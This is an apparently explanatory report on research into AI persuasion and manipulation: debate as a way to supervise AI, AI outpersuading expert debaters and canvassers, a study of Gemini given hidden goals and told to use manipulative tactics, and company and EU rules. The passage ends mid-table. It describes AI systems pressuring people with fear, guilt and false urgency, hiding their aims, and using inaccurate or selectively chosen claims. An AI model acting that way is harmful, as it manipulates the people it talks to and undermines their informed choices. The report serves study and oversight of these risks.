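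People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they would be to share them. Debunking the theory reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Promoting the theory increased that proportion by at most 9 points, and no increase was statistically significant. This caution might slow the spread of a false belief even when an AI has persuaded someone of it.

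### Two AIs before a judge

In AI debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who may be a human or a weaker model, chooses between them. The judge hears both sides before deciding, whereas a correction comes afterwards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge could find the right answer without knowing the subject.

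*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judges could not read it. Software marked each quotation that matched the text. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

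| What the judge had | Correct answers, human judges | Correct answers, AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, mainly by picking the best of up to 16 drafts, much as Hackenburg and colleagues later did. With a single adviser, this made AI judges less accurate, because it helped advisers more when they argued for a wrong answer. With two debaters, it made the judges more accurate, because it helped the debater with the right answer more.

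Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued with the help of relevant sources, either in a debate or as a single adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it at about 60%. The advantage of debate was clear among people with mainstream views but not among sceptics.

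The single adviser was more persuasive when it was right. When it rightly contradicted people who had started with the wrong answer, 75% of them switched, but 51% of people who had started with the right answer also switched to the wrong one when it wrongly contradicted them.

Having an opponent in the debate mainly protected judges who started with the right answer. Between 12% and 20% of them abandoned it after a debate, depending on how confident they had been, compared with between 27% and 41% after hearing from a single adviser. Debate was not clearly better than a single adviser at correcting judges who started out wrong.

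In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Judges who read a debate went from 41% to 58% correct, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51% to 49%.

The first group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so chance probably exaggerated its improvement. Two more groups read debates before discussing them with others, and improved by 11 and 4 points. Together, the three groups improved by about 10 points. Discussion then added little, but combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65%.

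### When an opponent protects the listener

An opponent can help by cancelling the other side's argument or by exposing what is wrong with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener starts with 50% confidence in the right answer, and that each side's argument shifts the log-odds by 1.2 towards its own answer. A truthful debater alone would raise the listener's confidence to 77%, and a dishonest one alone would lower it to 23%. If the listener hears both and the arguments cancel, confidence stays at 50%, which prevents the harm from the dishonest argument but also loses the benefit of the truthful one. If the truthful debater also shows that some of the other side's evidence is invented, and this halves the effect of the dishonest argument, the listener ends at 65%.

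Exposing a dishonest debater works only if the listener can tell who is right about the evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the dishonest debater could have made up a different story and the judge could not have known. A dishonest debater can also accuse an honest one of lying. Ordinary conversations usually have no software to mark which quotations are genuine.

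Carro and colleagues also cite earlier work in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at recognising the right answer. If both debaters are wrong about the answer, the one assigned the correct answer may argue for it badly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were better at persuading an AI judge when their side matched their prior beliefs, though its measure of those beliefs was weak. This would make the correct answer more persuasive on questions that models usually get right, and less persuasive on questions they usually get wrong.

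Finally, the judge must be able to use what the debaters say, and the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments often could not. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about the topic, it chose the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, even though one debater had argued for that answer.

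## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

In 2012 IBM began building Project Debater, a system meant to argue against human champions in front of a live audience. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. It searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence on the topic, and added general arguments that people had written in advance, such as that banning something can create a black market. To rebut an opponent, it predicted what they might say, listened for those claims and looked up a reply to each.

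In February 2019, Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former European university debating champion. Natarajan won the audience vote, but 79% of the audience already agreed with the machine's side before the debate, which left it only 21% to win over. In a separate test on 78 topics, raters who did not know the source of each opening speech scored Project Debater above every other automatic system but below expert debaters. Slonim told Scientific American, in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, that the system was "still somewhat inferior" to the experts on average.

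Two meta-analyses found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 experiments involving 53,977 participants. AI was slightly worse than humans at changing people's intentions, but about as good at changing their attitudes and behaviour. Most of the AI systems tested were very different from today's chatbots, and they included virtual assistants and robot journalists.

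*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered only language models. It included seven studies with 17,422 participants, which gave 12 comparisons with humans. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (interval −0.05 to 0.09). About three-quarters of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies, which the average hides. An analysis of those differences suggested that AI does better in conversations than in single messages. But it estimated six coefficients from only 12 results, and it also implied that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

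Besides using old models, these comparisons often gave the AI little room to win by saying more than a human could. Natarajan and Project Debater each had ten minutes to speak. In seven of Hölbling and colleagues' 12 comparisons, people read a single message, usually of fewer than 200 words.

### Champions, canvassers and a tournament

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments by some of the researchers behind the 77,000-person study. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 persuadees held 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions before and after talking to a human or an AI, without being told which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

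The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are no longer the strongest models. The persuaders followed the instruction to use information, which had worked best in the 77,000-person study. Their persuasive effect averaged about 13 points. The table compares this with the effects of four groups of humans.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
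|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The selected laypeople were the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round elimination tournament on the same task. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which positions everyone would argue for, choosing the ones they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half had held about 10,000 or more such conversations.

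The three skilled groups had good financial reason to try. Each had a top prize of £1,000. Debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for every conversation, averaging about £8, based on how persuasive they were compared with AI.

The tournament winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than random laypeople, although higher pay and practice may explain part of that. The debaters did only about a point better than the tournament winners, and that difference could be due to chance. Years of competitive debating therefore added surprisingly little. Debaters train to persuade adjudicators and audiences while facing an opponent, which is a different task from changing the mind of the person they are talking to.

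The table understates AI's lead over the debaters because it compares them with AI's average over three experiments. In the debaters' own experiment, AI led by 6 points rather than 4.6. The table may slightly overstate AI's lead over the canvassers.

AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3 to 9.6 points. Its lead was largest among people who initially disagreed with the position. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

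The researchers also looked for individuals who could match AI and found none. The best human persuader, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than AI's in the same experiments. This is limited evidence because each debater held only about 20 conversations per experiment. If changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 20 conversations has a margin of error of nearly 9 points. The statistical model accounts for this by pulling each person's estimate towards the group's average, which makes outstanding individuals hard to detect. But estimated skill also varied very little within each group, so people who reliably beat these AI models at this task are probably rare.

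### Coaching the debaters

Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them. To see if persuaders could do the same, the researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 returned. In two four-hour sessions, they used a tool that let them chat with the AI and read its instructions. The tool also showed how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have said in their place at any point.

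The debaters acted on the hint about volume, writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance. The resulting effect of 9.7 points was the highest of any human group, but still 4.1 points below that of AI in the same experiment.

The 54% increase amounted to only 1.6 claims, which implies a rise from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The AI made about 37, more than anyone could type in a quarter of an hour, even with coaching.

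### Holding AI to human length and speed

The same experiment included an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Slowing it down was simple, since the software could hold back each reply for about 92 seconds. Length was harder because models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day. If *E* is the intended average, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the conversations already collected, the next day's limit is

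(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

If the intended average is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 by the halfway point, the next limit is (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words. This would bring the final average back to 51, but in practice the average was 55.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 | 37 | – |
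| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 12 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | About 4.6 | −4.1 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | About 3 | −6.0 |

The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. This is the study's best evidence about why AI won, because the researchers assigned the constraint at random and otherwise kept the models and their instructions the same. But volume doesn't explain all of the AI's persuasiveness, since an AI writing at a debater's pace still had about twice the effect of random laypeople in the first experiment.

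Over an average conversation, the unconstrained AI wrote about 1,900 words, while a coached debater wrote about 280. People talking to a coached debater spent more than eight minutes waiting for replies, time they could have spent reading arguments if they had been talking to the AI.

Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The number of exchanges doesn't explain the difference, because people stayed as long with the constrained AI as with the unconstrained one.

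### Was it the number of claims?

The researchers think the AI was persuasive mainly because of the number of claims it made, and they offer two further pieces of evidence. First, when the AI had to be brief, people rated it about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower on making them feel understood and 6 on being enjoyable to talk to. Second, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and it was a better predictor than the number of words.

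The 89% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only four of the 13 groups were human and AI models differ in many ways besides how many claims they make. The tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters also fits this explanation poorly, since the AI made more than twice as many claims. When AI's claims fell from 37 to 12, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. If only the proportional change in claims mattered, the coached debaters, with 4.6 claims, should have been about 3.6 points less persuasive than the constrained AI.

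The debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim than the AI. The researchers' analysis gives weak support for this. At an equal number of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI (interval −0.1 to 3.0) when the constrained AI was included, but not when it was left out. The debaters may have picked better arguments, explained them better, or said persuasive things that a fact-checker would not count as claims.

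Other studies also find that AI says more than humans do. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 made more arguments and offered practical help, such as naming vegan brands, while the humans were better at asking questions. Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as the 77,000-person study with a newer model, which made 2 claims per message, nearly three times the earlier average. The change of model likely explains the increase, but the two studies were not a controlled comparison.

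### Three ways in which more claims could persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists three possible reasons why more claims would persuade better, and its data cannot separate them:

- each claim adds a little to the case;
- a longer list is more likely to contain the argument that this listener is open to;
- people take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

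Under the second possibility, making many claims would substitute for knowing the listener. Suppose, using invented figures, that each claim has a 5% chance of mattering to a given person. The chance that at least one of *n* independent claims matters to them is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 23% for 5 claims, 46% for 12, and 85% for 37. A persuader who already knew what mattered to the listener could get the same result with a single claim.

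On this account, the AI can fit its argument to the audience without any theory of mind, because it supplies the arguments and listeners choose among them. In the high street example, a speaker who recited all four true arguments did better than one who had picked the best two for the listener. The account would also help explain why personal information added so little in the 77,000-person study, since a model that makes 20 claims will often include one that suits the listener anyway.

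An experiment could test this by recording which claims listeners found most convincing and then showing only those claims to similar people. If the second explanation is right, this short list should persuade about as well as the full one. If each claim adds something, the short list should do worse. If people are merely impressed by the number of claims, a long list of weak claims should do nearly as well as a long list of strong ones.

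The answer affects whether this counts as rational persuasion. In the first two cases, people respond to reasons they can inspect. In the third, they respond to the number of facts, which means little when a model can produce as many for either side. In the 77,000-person study, telling models to cite other people's opinions nearly tripled the number of claims they made without making them more persuasive, which gives some reason to doubt that number alone is enough.

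The human persuaders said that in 71% of conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI outperformed them by 6 points. The persuaders chose their own methods, so this isn't a fair test of which works best.

### Do people argue back less with AI?

Another explanation is that people behave differently when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion.

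People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino thinks this is because people believe AI can't be persuaded, either because it has no real opinions or because someone has fixed them in advance, so they see no point in arguing with it. People who argue back produce reasons for their own view and become more attached to it. Debaters who prepare an assigned side seem to persuade themselves in a similar way.

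In further experiments, AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they could not answer. Tomaino takes these results as evidence that counterarguing explains the advantage. All three fit that explanation well, although the topic was when to exercise, on which few people have strong views to defend.

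This could have affected the contests with debaters too. Nobody told persuadees which partners were AI, but a 300-word reply that arrives in under a second is a strong clue. The constrained AI seemed 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, so it may have been less persuasive partly because people argued back at what they took to be a person, and not only because of the missing claims.

The effect is probably modest, since perceived humanness changed less than the ratings for argument strength and learning. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports on a study in which talking to an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI. Volume may also reduce counterarguing by itself, since someone who receives five claims at once can answer only one or two before the next five arrive. In that case the two explanations overlap.

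The contests also tested a suggestion from the study of the quiz with Claude, that AI wins by sounding certain. The AI models used fewer words like "absolutely" and "completely" than the human persuaders did, though they also hedged less. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce AI's lead, so sounding certain does not explain it in these contests.

### Listeners barely noticed false claims

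If people were persuaded by evidence, they should have been less persuaded when the evidence was wrong. The researchers fact-checked the claims automatically and compared the results with persuadees' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between that rating and the share of inaccurate claims was only 0.05. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones were, and just as strongly associated with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

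Across the 13 groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did (89% against 75%).

These are correlations, because the researchers did not randomly swap true claims for false ones. Even so, they count against Stafford's conclusion that the truth will have an advantage. If listeners respond to facts but cannot tell which ones are true, how well informed they are depends on the persuader's accuracy. Some models here were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

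Unlike the quiz-takers who caught Claude arguing for wrong answers, these listeners probably knew too little about the details of policy to notice.

### Raising money for charity

People can change a rating on a screen without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

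Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, compared with a control group that had a non-political chat. The difference was 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Claude persuaded more people to give something, by 6 percentage points, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

The gap is much wider than for opinions, where canvassers had a little over half of AI's effect. This may be partly because the canvassers were presumably more used to talking to donors than typing to them, and because giving away part of an unexpected £1 is easier than setting up a monthly payment. This experiment also had no constrained AI, so nobody knows whether volume explains the result.

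Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques, although the researchers had told it to use only one. The difference was largest for helping people plan how they would act. The researchers acknowledge that people who have just given money may judge the whole conversation more favorably. This could also have raised the earlier ratings for argument strength and learning, which makes them weaker evidence for the claim-density explanation.

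### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. In the three experiments on political opinions, 2,782 people rated their agreement a second time, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

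Only AI's effect was still detectable, and its lead over the humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). It is remarkable that a 14-minute chat still had any effect after so long, and politeness towards the researchers does not easily explain it. But most of the effect had gone, so a campaign that talked to voters in the winter would have little remaining effect on them by the autumn.

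Psychologists would expect opinions that people adopt without much thought to fade faster, so if AI had won by overwhelming its listeners, its effect should have faded faster than the humans'. AI kept 14% of its effect and humans kept 5%, so AI's didn't seem to fade faster. But the intervals are wide enough that the two could easily have faded at the same rate, or AI's somewhat faster.

When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

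### Typed conversations between strangers

To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Debaters who had spent eight hours researching an issue still had to type out every argument during the conversation. In an ordinary campaign, a canvasser could keep a file of prepared paragraphs and paste in whichever suited the voter. Since the constrained AI only tied with the debaters, a human with such a file might close much of the gap with the unconstrained AI, but nobody has tested this.

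If the AI leads because it produces more words, its lead should be smaller in a spoken conversation, and smaller still in a formal debate with equal speaking time, like the one Project Debater lost. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute in writing, counting the time they spent reading and thinking. People speak at around 150, and an AI can't speak much faster and still be understood. It would still have more facts available than most people. The researchers also note that rapport and standing may count for more face to face, although earlier studies have found only a small advantage for video over text.

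The persuaders and persuadees were also strangers. Neither the canvassers nor the AI had the trust that a doctor has when messaging a patient, or a friend when messaging a friend. Other professionals, such as salespeople or politicians, might do better than debaters. The persuadees had signed up for paid surveys and were paid about £12 an hour, so the persuader had their attention for a quarter of an hour. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting this attention is the hard part outside an experiment. A voter who closes the window after the first 300-word reply has read perhaps six of the 37 claims.

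## A test for harmful manipulation and the rules built on such tests

Most experiments on persuasion measure how much people changed their minds, but not whether the persuader treated them fairly. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure both. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India made a decision about public policy, money or health. About two-thirds of them discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025.

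### Counting tactics and counting changed minds

The researchers separate propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, which is how often people's beliefs or choices change. If propensity predicted efficacy, a developer could estimate a model's influence from transcripts instead of recruiting thousands of people before every release.

They assigned participants at random to three groups:

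- **Told to manipulate.** The model had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Given only a goal.** The model had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- **Cards.** Participants read one-sided information cards and did not talk to the model.

In the policy experiments, the model argued for or against a national policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with an annual cash payment. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast sleep aid that could leave them groggy and a slower one with less risk.

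To measure propensity, another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics that El-Sayed and colleagues had described:

- appeals to fear;
- appeals to guilt;
- maligning other people or groups;
- casting doubt on the listener's surroundings;
- casting doubt on the listener's own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

Gemini used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If the tactics were spread randomly across replies, about 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one when the model was told to manipulate, and about 37% when it was given only a goal. The real shares are probably lower, because the tactics are likely to cluster in some conversations.

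### More tactics, but little more influence

To measure efficacy, the researchers counted how many people switched to the view the model supported or became surer of it. They also offered people ways to act on their decision. In the policy experiments, for example, people could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus. The table shows where the groups clearly differed.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
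|---|---|---|---|
| Became surer | Both AI groups above cards | Told to manipulate above goal only, and both above cards | Goal only below cards |
| Switched sides | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards | Told to manipulate above the other two |
| Signed a petition or asked for expert advice | Both AI groups above cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Committed money | No clear difference | Both AI groups above cards | No clear difference |

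In the policy experiments, the share of Gemini's replies with a manipulative tactic more than tripled when it was told to manipulate, but its influence did not detectably increase on any of the four outcomes. Across all three subjects, the researchers report that the manipulative version had a clear advantage on only two of the twelve outcomes.

Manipulative tactics could still have increased switching by a few percentage points without the policy experiments detecting it. If participants were spread evenly, each AI group had about 1,100 people, and perhaps half of them started on the opposing side and could switch. The margin of error on the difference in switching would then be up to six percentage points.

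The two AI groups differed in more than tactics, because only the goal-only model was told not to deceive. False claims could explain why the manipulative version did better in finance and health. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't say what the model did differently in finance and health.

People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned others or cast doubt on the listener's surroundings. None of the tactics was clearly associated with what people did afterwards. These are correlations, and the direction of cause is unclear. For example, a model may start appealing to fear because the listener is already resisting.

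The rise in petition signatures could follow from the change in opinions, even if people became no more willing to act on their beliefs. Each participant saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures on the model's side, so anyone the model persuaded to switch sides became able to add to the count.

The weak results for health may be due as much to the cards as to Gemini. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, and these cards swayed people more than those in the other experiments, which left Gemini less room to do better. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safeguards made it stick closely to the information it had been given.

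Results from India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, although fewer of them became surer of their views. But these comparisons combined the experimental groups, so they may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give money rather than how easily an AI can manipulate them. The differences are still a good reason not to assume that results from Americans apply everywhere.

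### Why a transcript is not enough

The eight tactics are mostly forms of emotional and social pressure. The list doesn't include inventing a statistic, or picking a true one because the rest of the evidence points the other way. In the 77,000-person study, the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive contained an average of about seven inaccurate claims each, but a judge looking for the eight tactics could find none in any of those conversations.

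Adding false claims to the list would help, but the list would still not cover selective true claims. Suppose that ten towns have closed their high streets to cars, and that shop takings rose in three of them and fell in seven. A campaigner tells a shopkeeper, "Takings went up in three towns that did this."

The shopkeeper starts out 50% sure that closing the street helps trade. They expect takings to rise in 70% of towns if closing helps and in 30% if it doesn't. If they treat the three towns as a fair sample, their odds rise by a factor of (0.7/0.3)^3, or 12.7, and they end up 93% sure. All ten results would multiply the odds by (0.7/0.3)^3 × (0.3/0.7)^7, or 0.034, and leave them 3% sure.

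A campaigner who names only those three towns is being honest if they have heard of no others and would mention any they knew of, but is manipulating the shopkeeper if they know about the other seven and hide them. The campaigner says the same sentence in both cases, so nobody could tell from a transcript whether they knew about the other seven and left them out.

The campaigner could also tailor the argument to the shopkeeper honestly. They may care mainly about fumes but talk about takings because the shopkeeper cares about those. They say that takings fell in seven towns and rose in three, that all three had added bus routes, and that the local plan includes a new route. This argument is as carefully chosen for its audience as the misleading one, but the shopkeeper has the information they need to reject it.

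A judge can also mistake a legitimate appeal to fear for manipulation. A doctor who tells a smoker the truth about lung cancer is appealing to fear. Whether that is manipulative depends on whether the fear is proportionate to the danger, and the judge needs another source to know how great the danger is.

Researchers can recover some of what a chatbot's transcript leaves out by asking the same model to argue the other side. If it immediately mentions the seven towns, it had access to them when it mentioned only three. This fits Jones and Bergen's behavioural definition of strategic deception.

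### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

The tests described so far gave the model a goal. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in conversations where nobody had asked the model to persuade. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations into opening questions. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then answered a simulated user who replied in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing. For comparison, some of the 6,000 simulated conversations included an instruction to persuade.

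Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies using a list of 40 techniques. Without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one. Logical appeal was the most common, appearing in 69% of replies, followed by framing (presenting something in a particular light) in 34%. In conversations about mental health, 53% of replies offered encouragement, compared with 20% overall.

The near-100% figure is mostly due to the broad list of techniques, which includes giving reasons, so a model that explains why the sky is blue may count as persuading. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues' 8.8% is a better guide to manipulation, although their model had a hidden goal and an ordinary assistant usually doesn't. They also found that manipulative tactics were more common with simulated users than with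 real people, so the frequencies in an audit that uses simulated users may not carry over to real conversations.

The comparisons within the audit are more informative. Of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63% contained a technique and only 23% used logical appeal. The humans relied more on negative emotions and on the experiences of ordinary people. Reddit comments can be very short, which leaves less room for any technique. But the difference in which techniques humans and AI used matches the experiments in which AI persuaded with facts and arguments while people preferred stories and questions.

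When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the use of framing rose by 18 percentage points, and the share of replies that encouraged users to reflect fell from about 21% to under 4%. A drop like that could be a useful warning sign, because it shows a model steering people without threats, lies or appeals to guilt.

The labels are uncertain. Two experts annotated a sample of AI replies, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.85 when common techniques dominated the average but 0.60 when every technique counted equally. If experts disagree about the rarer techniques, an automatic judge trained or checked on their labels will also be least reliable on those techniques.

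### OpenAI drops persuasion and then brings it back

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It removed persuasion in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm;
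- tests can measure it;
- the harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- the harm was not already possible with the tools of 2021;
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which ones it failed. The experiments show that persuasion is measurable, and holding millions of private conversations at once for very little money is arguably new. The better reasons for leaving it out are severity and speed, since it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to changes in opinion, and those changes happen gradually and mostly fade. But elections are hard to reverse, so a harm that builds up slowly can still be impossible to remedy.

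The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels showing where content came from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

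In May 2026, OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. One of these is the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires companies to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

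OpenAI sets three capability levels for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It defines the risk mainly as coordinated campaigns, such as election interference, and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. So although OpenAI has restored the category, no manipulation test result would stop a release.

### Google DeepMind's capability level

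Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind (2026) links the study by Akbulut and colleagues to this threshold.

Under the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the level if it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important contexts, and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably result. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company must show that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company calls this level exploratory too, and gives no figure for how large a change counts as substantial.

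The same version added warning levels that are reached earlier, when the potential harm is significant but not severe. They cover biological and other weapons and models that could undermine human control, but not manipulation. This gap is odd because the experiments suggest that persuasion would do damage by shifting many people slightly, well before anyone could call the harm severe. Google DeepMind cites the slower pace of this harm, and society's ability to defend itself, as reasons not to require costlier security for models capable of manipulation.

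Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. This matters more for manipulation than for most risks, because the company chooses which tactics count, which comparison group to use and how large a change matters. All three choices affect whether a model appears to have crossed the threshold.

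### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which draws on the European Commission's guidelines, explains that the ban covers selling, supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

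The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. Under Recital 29 of the AI Act, the harm may build up over time, so the ban could cover harm from small effects that a chatbot repeats. But the guidelines divide harm into physical, psychological and economic types, and a voter who changed their mind about immigration because of a false statistic has not obviously suffered any of these. Political targeting, for example, can significantly affect citizens without doing them significant harm in this sense, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

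The guidelines also protect "lawful persuasion", which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes as appealing to reason and emotions while explaining the AI system's objectives and how it works. The chatbots in the 77,000-person study would not qualify, because the researchers told them to hide their aim. Such a chatbot would be illegal only if it also met the other conditions for a ban, but a company that discloses the aim faces much less legal risk.

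### Which methods of persuasion the rules would catch

The table applies the DeepMind study's list of tactics and the EU ban to persuasion methods used in experiments. The last column is a judgement based on the guidelines, not on court rulings, and assumes that significant harm is likely.

| What the persuader does | On the list of eight tactics? | Within the EU ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressures people with fear, guilt or false urgency | Yes | Probably, if it impairs their decision |
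| Deliberately invents evidence or a personal history | Mostly not | Probably |
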